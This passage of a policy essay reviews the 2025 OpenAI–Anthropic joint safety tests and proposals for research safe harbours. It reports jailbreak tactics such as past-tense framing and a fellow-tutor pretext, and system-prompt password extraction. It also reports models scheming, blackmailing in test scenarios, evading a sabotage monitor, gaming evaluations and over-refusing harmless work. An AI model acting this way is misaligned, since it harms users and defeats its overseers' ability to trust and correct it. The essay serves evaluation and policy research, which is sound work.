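OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some "model-external" safeguards, meaning filters around the model, but neither lists which ones. The models kept their trained refusals, so neither company received a helpful-only version of the other's model. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* describes versions with fewer "built-in safeguards", but the companies' own accounts mention relaxing only external ones.

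The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. Neither mentions a right to block the other's findings.

### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI first tested whether the models followed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks an operator's standing instructions above a user's messages. It hid a password in the standing instructions and sent messages designed to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. Claude did slightly better than o3 in longer conversations meant to make the models break their instructions. That comparison favours Claude, because OpenAI's red-teamers had developed the conversations against OpenAI's own models and replayed them unchanged on Claude.

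Claude at first seemed to resist jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tried about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions. Claude was most vulnerable to questions in the past tense. When asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked "in the past", both Claude models listed some with a disclaimer, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

OpenAI's main score covers only the tenth of attempts whose answers an automatic grader rated most harmful. The score is the average of 1 − badness over that tenth, where badness is the grader's rating. If OpenAI takes the tenth from all 1,200 attempts together, it contains 120 answers. A model that refused every request would then score 90/120, or 0.75, if the grader wrongly rated only 30 refusals (2.5% of all attempts) as fully harmful. OpenAI checked answers by hand and found many grading mistakes, most often in Claude's answers. It concluded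 that these mistakes explained most of the apparent gap on this test.

In a gentler test, the models had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer. The most effective prompt, a calm message written as if from a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, got all but one model to give the answer away. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning.

The models differed most on factual questions they had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models declined up to 70% of these, mostly because they were uncertain, not because they treated the questions as harmful. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer and made many more errors. On one of the two tests, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

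Whether it is better to decline or answer depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose two models are each right on half the questions they answer. Out of 100 questions, a model that declines 70 gets 15 right and 15 wrong, and a model that declines none gets 50 right and 50 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, their scores are 15 − 15*k* and 50 − 50*k*. The model that always answers scores higher if *k* is below 1 and lower if *k* is above 1.

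OpenAI also tested for scheming, which here meant taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. It used 13 simulated tasks designed with Apollo Research. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that using the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each task 100 times and averaged the scheming rates. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall, and Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports an average below 25% for every model.

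OpenAI also counted the tasks in which each model never schemed, because an average scheming rate does not show how the scheming was spread across tasks. A model that schemed every time in one task and never in the other twelve would average 1/13, or 7.7%.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 to play the users and invent the surrounding situations, starting from 250 short scenarios. Bowman and colleagues averaged scores from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Opus 4 scored the conversations without seeing the tested model's name, unless the model identified itself. Long conversations can reveal a model that refuses at first and complies later. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests for missing such changes, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies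 strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when their standing instructions encouraged it. Successful requests included ones for help with buying nuclear material on the dark web, making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events. A simple, direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but tended to need a more elaborate pretext, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. Because the average scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, Anthropic treats only clear differences between models as meaningful.

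The cautious o3 also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In one conversation, o3 was set up as a security assistant and refused to review a requirements document. Anthropic found these refusals most often in fields like cybersecurity, where outside researchers also run into them.

In separate fictional scenarios designed to tempt models into harmful acts, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to adapt the scenarios for these two models, so the figures aren't comparable with those for other models. Another test measured whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, which Anthropic thought was mainly because they handled the test's tools better.

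All these results are for models from mid-2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports appeared, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 had improved significantly on misuse. The companies' newer models include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and the old rankings are weak evidence of how they behave.

### What an ordinary account could have found

Much of the exercise needed no special access. Any API customer could have asked Claude the factual questions or hidden a password in its system prompt, although some of the attacks would have broken the usage policies.

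The misuse findings depended more on the agreement. An API filter might have stopped a conversation about nuclear material before the model answered, and hundreds of such conversations from one account would probably have led to a warning or a ban. But neither company reports having repeated the tests with all the filters on, so outsiders can't tell how many of the harmful answers a customer would have received.

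Outsiders also lacked Anthropic's helpful-only auditor, which could write harmful requests that an ordinary Claude might have refused to write. A second auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, ran 50 investigations of each model and still found prompts that drew harmful answers from all six. An outside team could therefore have used a public model to find part of the problem, if someone had relaxed the filters for that team.

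OpenAI's comparison of the models' written reasoning would have been the hardest result to reproduce. It found that o3 was typically explicit when it was about to lie, while Opus 4 seemed to avoid the language of deception even when it misled people. Only OpenAI could read o3's full reasoning, so Anthropic had to leave out every test that relied on it. OpenAI could read Opus 4's reasoning through Anthropic's API, but the API normally returned a summary for Claude 4 models, and OpenAI doesn't mention receiving the full text. If OpenAI saw summaries, the summarising may partly explain Opus 4's more guarded wording.

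### Tests built for other models

Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic's main testing program put tool commands in the text of the conversation, a format it had optimised for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's dedicated mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, often by claiming to use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic also didn't preserve the models' reasoning between turns, which may have made o3 and o4-mini look less capable of sabotage than they were. The tests left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's testing software didn't support it.

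These problems made the rival's models look weaker, but each company's test design could favour the rival. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses in the tester's own models but may miss those in the rival's. Nobody measured how far the two effects offset each other, so small differences in the companies' results mean little.

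### No public repeat in 2026

No developers are publicly known to have completed a similar exchange in 2026. iAfrica reported that Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers involved, had hoped such exchanges would become a "regular practice". But he and his colleagues expected them to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for others to use could be more scalable.

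OpenAI and Anthropic discussed another round of testing, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in 2026. Each would have had API access only to the other's released models, and neither would have kept the other's data. Not keeping the data would reduce the risk of distillation, but it might also prevent anyone from rechecking the transcripts behind a disputed finding.

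Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as continuing on 22 September. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for an investor site, relayed a second-hand account that the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Neither company has published results from a second round.

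In September, Elon Musk proposed a wider scheme in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would test each other's models before release. He acknowledged that his rivals hadn't agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

A joint body may eventually arrange such tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. There is no public sign that it has organised any tests between developers.

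Developers also study rivals' models without an exchange. Anthropic describes a project led by participants in its Fellows programme, with researchers from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The team generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between conflicting principles, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them.

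Outsiders had only a supporting role in the 2025 exchange. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped arrange it, and OpenAI based some of its tests on published research. No university is known to have tested the models with the same filters relaxed.

### Rivals as examiners

Rival developers have advantages in testing each other's models. They know how to build these tests, have unrestricted models to run them with and can afford thousands of long conversations. They also depend less on a developer's goodwill than small evaluators, who face what NPR called a "lopsided power dynamic". In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering results about each other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 had given details of how to weaponise anthrax, but also that o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models.

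In early August 2025, after the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude*, Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms, which ban building competing products. Anthropic promised to keep some access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation but did not explain how this would work. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry and that its own API remained available to Anthropic.

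The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a rival's access during a joint project, although nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing OpenAI for its test results. A two-way exchange adds another pressure, because a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return.

Rivals also share interests. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many of the industry's views on safety are genuine, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper models. Ehsan warns that two leading companies certifying each other could keep out competitors without making models much safer, and notes that Microsoft has invested in both. Two developers could report each other's faults honestly and still avoid subjects awkward for both, such as how much legitimate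 research their filters block.

A developer also has good reason to show a rival less than it shows an independent evaluator. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that METR's six researchers have access to almost everything at Anthropic except user data, legal material and model architecture. Anthropic would be unlikely to offer OpenAI the same access, because a competitor could use what it learned about training. Liability may also discourage exchanges. Musk argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival's warning. That would make the warning hard to ignore, but it would also give the company's lawyers a reason to avoid receiving one.

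In the open letter mentioned earlier, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI Evaluator Forum asks that embedded evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, a condition a rival developer can't meet. The Forum also asks for several organisations with different expertise, so a rival could still contribute tests alongside independent groups.

An exchange between two companies also leaves out everyone else's models. Gray Swan, a startup that tests models from many developers, measured how often the models got a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even thorough testing between OpenAI and Anthropic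 would have missed the two worst results. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, though it has developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

Rivals are therefore a useful addition to independent researchers but a poor replacement for them. In a future exchange, a company that relaxes its filters for a competitor could do the same for a vetted university team that chooses its own tests and publishes separately. The university would need security checks, but it would be much less likely than a competitor to use the model's answers to build a rival product.

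## Safe harbours and legal duties to admit researchers

A university team can join a trusted-access programme or a test between developers only if a company lets it in. A safe harbour would protect anyone who follows published rules, even people the company doesn't know. Longpre and 22 colleagues proposed one for AI in March 2024. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue hackers who look for flaws in order to report them. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI.

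### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

The first of the proposal's two parts is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure rules. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up copyright claims over bypassed safeguards, and waive any terms that forbid the study. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith. The promise can't prevent criminal prosecution, and generating some material, particularly certain images, can be a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues want governments to deal with those cases through guidance or legislation.

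The second part is a technical safe harbour, because a developer that never sues can still end a project by closing an account. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it wrongly suspended. It also couldn't use possible harm to the company as a reason to limit a study.

In return, the researcher would test only the systems the developer listed, and would not disrupt them or deliberately read other people's data. If she came across private data by accident, she would stop, report it and delete her copies. She would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Within those limits, she could study any behaviour the usage policy forbids, including responses to jailbreaks.

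The protection a safe harbour gives a researcher depends largely on who decides whether she acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their policies for security research. A researcher whose results embarrassed the company would then depend on its goodwill. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company doesn't make this decision alone.

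### How others could vouch for an account

Universities and nonprofits could authorise researchers instead of the company. Each institution would receive its own API keys, choose who may use them, and answer for any misuse. Meta has already worked with the University of Michigan in this way to give researchers access to social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggest trying the approach through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government scheme that shares computing resources with researchers. They acknowledge that a developer could undermine the arrangement by choosing only a few partners.

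The other way is for the researcher to register her study first, and for the developer to review it if its systems flag her account. She would give her name, API key and affiliation, the timeline, and the forbidden topics she planned to raise. If her account was flagged, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check whether she belonged to a recognised institution, whether the flagged messages fitted her plan, and whether she had broken the disclosure rules. If they were still worried, they could suspend the account and contact her institution.

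She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days. That is quick for a university committee but slow for this kind of research, because Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. A 30-day suspension could last for much of the time that a version is the newest.

### Seven developers, then and now

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024. The table shows the four measures that matter most to a researcher who fears a ban. "Partly" in the first column usually means the protection covered only conventional security flaws.

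| | Safe harbour | Disclosed how it enforced its policy | Gave users reasons | Accepted appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere | Partly | No | No | No |

OpenAI came closest to a full safe harbour. After reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, it extended its protection to "academic model safety research", though the scope was unclear. They also emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no reply. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if the tester reported any harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the attack.

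Anthropic and Google have since started accepting appeals, but there is less sign of progress on protecting safety research. OpenAI's security page welcomes reports from hackers acting in good faith, but its latest usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", so it is hard to tell whether an uninvited jailbreak study is protected. Google's 2025 AI bounty excluded jailbreaks.

Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing done only to find a reportable vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Under the policy, researchers should do no more than is "minimally required" to show that the flaw exists. This makes sense for a flaw that exposes customer data, where one example is enough, but it would suit a jailbreak study badly, because measuring a success rate takes many attempts.

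The ratings for Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere are more than two years old and may no longer be accurate. The comparison also left out xAI and the Chinese developers.

### A standard way to report flaws

A researcher who finds a jailbreak also needs to know whom to tell. A jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on GPT, Gemini and hundreds of products built on these models, but researchers often report it to only one company or to nobody. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a plan by 34 authors for a standard report and a centre to distribute it. The centre would send each report to the affected developers, hosting services and government agencies, and set a publication date.

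The form has fields for the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For harmful outputs, researchers should also report how often they appear, which helps a developer check a repair. Suppose a jailbreak originally worked in 10% of attempts, and after a patch it fails 300 times in a row. If it still worked 1% of the time, 300 straight failures would happen in about 5% of such tests, so the developer could be fairly confident that the rate had fallen below 1%, but not that the jailbreak had stopped working altogether.

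Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report anonymously. This would help someone who fears being singled out, but a developer that stores conversations could use the prompts and the time of the test in her report to search for her account. She would therefore still need a promise that the developer wouldn't use the report to ban her.

The plan calls for developers to take legal action only if there is evidence that researchers broke the rules. This usefully shifts the burden of proof, because researchers wouldn't have to prove their good intentions. But the plan is not binding, and the announcement's wording on safe harbour covers legal action, not account bans or classifiers.

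### HackerOne's standard statement

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a ready-made legal safe harbour statement in January. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action over it, to make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims over the authorised work.

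HackerOne's statement goes further than older ones such as IBM's (2025), which defines good-faith research as looking for security flaws. HackerOne's also covers unintended outputs and attempts to get past a model's safety measures, including studies that the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research may not cover.

Adopting the statement is voluntary, but according to HackerOne's guide, a customer who switches it on needs the company's help to switch it off. The customer also shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, or remove protection from research already done. On both points, the statement is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted in 2024.

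The safe harbour statement covers only systems that the organisation adopting it owns and lists for testing. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on Claude and adopts the statement. The bank can authorise attacks on its chatbot, but it can't waive Anthropic's ban on jailbreaking Claude, so a researcher who gets past Claude's safeguards through the chatbot may still breach Anthropic's rules. A developer could also adopt the statement but leave its main model off the list.

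HackerOne's AI statement deals with lawsuits and doesn't mention account bans or classifiers. Its exceptions to the terms of service might help a researcher argue against a ban, since she wouldn't have broken the rule cited against her. But OpenAI's consumer terms also allow it to close an account over use that could cause harm, and an exception for research wouldn't necessarily remove that power. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but doesn't name any company that has adopted the statement.

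### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risks". These developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Breaking the code isn't itself an offence, but a signatory that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

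The code requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The developer appoints these evaluators, so the requirement doesn't help a researcher who hasn't been asked.

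Under a separate measure on monitoring models after release, signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules similar to those in the 2024 proposal. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

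Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account, and a version with few safeguards would also solve the classifier problem. The code therefore covers lawsuits, bans and filters, while neither the 2025 plan nor HackerOne's statement covers all three. But it protects only evaluators the developer has accepted. An uninvited researcher can apply under published criteria, but if the developer rejects her, she has only an ordinary account under the ordinary terms.

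### Letting a regulator choose

EU law already lets regulators, rather than companies, decide which researchers get access to some platform data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a researcher can ask a national regulator for access to data held by a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the researcher, the platform must provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, but the regulator decides whether to grant them.

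An easier route, also open to nonprofits, covers data that is already public. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of research. One of its complaints was that X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically. The Commission in effect treated this clause as an unlawful barrier to research. No regulator is known to have done the same for an AI developer's ban on jailbreaking.

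This law requires companies to give researchers access to data about a service's risks, even researchers they would rather keep out. It would do little for the studies discussed here, because they need access to a model with its filters relaxed, which the law doesn't grant.

An equivalent for AI could keep the same procedure but change what the researcher receives. A regulator would check the researcher's institution, funding, security and study plan, then require the developer to issue a key that the developer couldn't suspend without the regulator's agreement. For dangerous subjects, the regulator could also require a version of the model without the relevant classifier. The regulator would need staff who understand both jailbreaks and virology, and it would have to approve researchers while the model was still in use.

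### The American audit laws

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the US Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety research. The states that have legislated since then have concentrated on audits.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year. The requirement applies from 2028 to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty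 is at most 0.6% of such a company's annual revenue.

The developer picks and pays the auditor, so a university team that nobody has hired gets no access and can't sue for it. The law may still help a little by making it easier for developers to grant access voluntarily. Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, lending a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. If the final law kept that definition, a developer could give a laboratory an unreleased model without taking on the duties that come with deployment.

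SB 813, one of two laws California passed in September, creates a voluntary system in which the state certifies independent organisations to assess AI models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until January 2028 to start certifying organisations. The office of the law's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, says these organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. A small nonprofit could in principle qualify, but certification alone doesn't oblige developers to give it access to their models.

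Testing may also cost a lot. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is about 400 times the $1,000 that OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered. An organisation with a state certificate might still rely on the company it was assessing to pay for the tests.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. These are good rules for the appointed auditors that Illinois now requires, and Anthropic's choice of an evaluator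 with business ties to the company shows why a state might want them.

California's *AB 1405* probably won't make a university researcher's jailbreak study illegal. The State Assembly's analysis of a 2025 version of the bill defined a covered audit as one that a state law requires. An unsolicited academic study wouldn't meet that definition, though the legislature later amended the bill. Neither Californian law appears to protect such a study from a lawsuit or a ban.

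### When a misuser claims to be a researcher

A published promise to protect researchers gives attackers a reason to pose as researchers. How much this matters depends on what they would gain by it. A legal safe harbour gives them very little, because someone planning a crime isn't usually worried about being sued for breach of contract. It also protects only people who have followed the rules, and a court can check afterwards whether they did.

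A technical safe harbour gives someone who falsely claims to be a researcher more time to find a way past a model's safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts and the developer normally bans an account after 20. The attacker's chance of success before the ban is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If a false research claim let the same account make 2,000 attempts, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

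That risk is real, and developers are right to take it seriously. But an attacker who can open 100 accounts gets 2,000 attempts anyway. Resellers have run far more accounts than that, and the operator of the chikungunya relay returned within days of the bans. The extra danger comes mainly from attackers who are capable enough to use the answer but can't easily get another account. Longpre and colleagues think the benefits of their proposal outweigh the risk, though they admit the question needs more evidence and that they should have addressed the counterarguments more fully.

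They offer several safeguards, but these work much better for some studies than for others. For example, one team might want to send thousands of jailbreaks to Fable 5.2, while another might want to find out whether the model can help someone repair a failed virus experiment.

Review after the fact suits the jailbreak team because most of the harm is reversible. If the developer finds that the team broke the rules, it can close the accounts and patch the jailbreak. But it can't take back an answer given in the virus test, so if the virologist was lying, she may already have the missing step by the time a reviewer finds out.

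Registering beforehand would help with both studies, since an impostor would have to give a name and a plan that staff could compare with the traffic. A criminal would probably prefer an anonymous account, but a scientist in a state weapons programme might not mind registering, because she could honestly describe her project as vaccine research. Registration also gives the developer advance notice, so the developer could quietly add a filter before a jailbreak study started and make the model look safer than it had been. To prevent this, an independent body could hold the detailed plan and let the developer see it only after the study's traffic had been flagged.

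Involving a host institution brings in someone who knows the researcher. Universities that work with dangerous pathogens usually have biosafety committees that can judge a virology plan, but few have anyone who regularly reviews jailbreaks. In biology, though, the institution may be part of the problem. The chikungunya project was planned at a military institute, which would presumably have vouched for it. For jailbreaks, the greater difficulty is persuading a university to accept responsibility for what its researchers do with its keys. A researcher without a university would have to find a willing nonprofit.

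The simplest safeguard is to limit the safe harbour by subject. This would narrow the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, which covers everything the usage policy forbids. A developer could protect attacks that try to extract insults, private data or fraud advice, and exclude instructions for weapons. The virus team would get no protection, but the jailbreak team could do much of its work without obtaining anything dangerous. For example, the developer could forbid the model to discuss a harmless invented substance, guard that topic with the usual type of classifier, and invite anyone to try to break through. However, an attack that worked on the invented substance might fail against the real biology filter.

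The virus team would also gain little from a broader safe harbour, because a promise not to suspend its account doesn't turn off the classifiers. It would still receive answers from Opus, or none, so it needs trusted access or an evaluation contract. That isn't a problem for the jailbreak team, which wants to test the classifiers. Developers could offer a safe harbour for jailbreak studies that don't involve weapons without waiting for an agreement on how to vet biologists.
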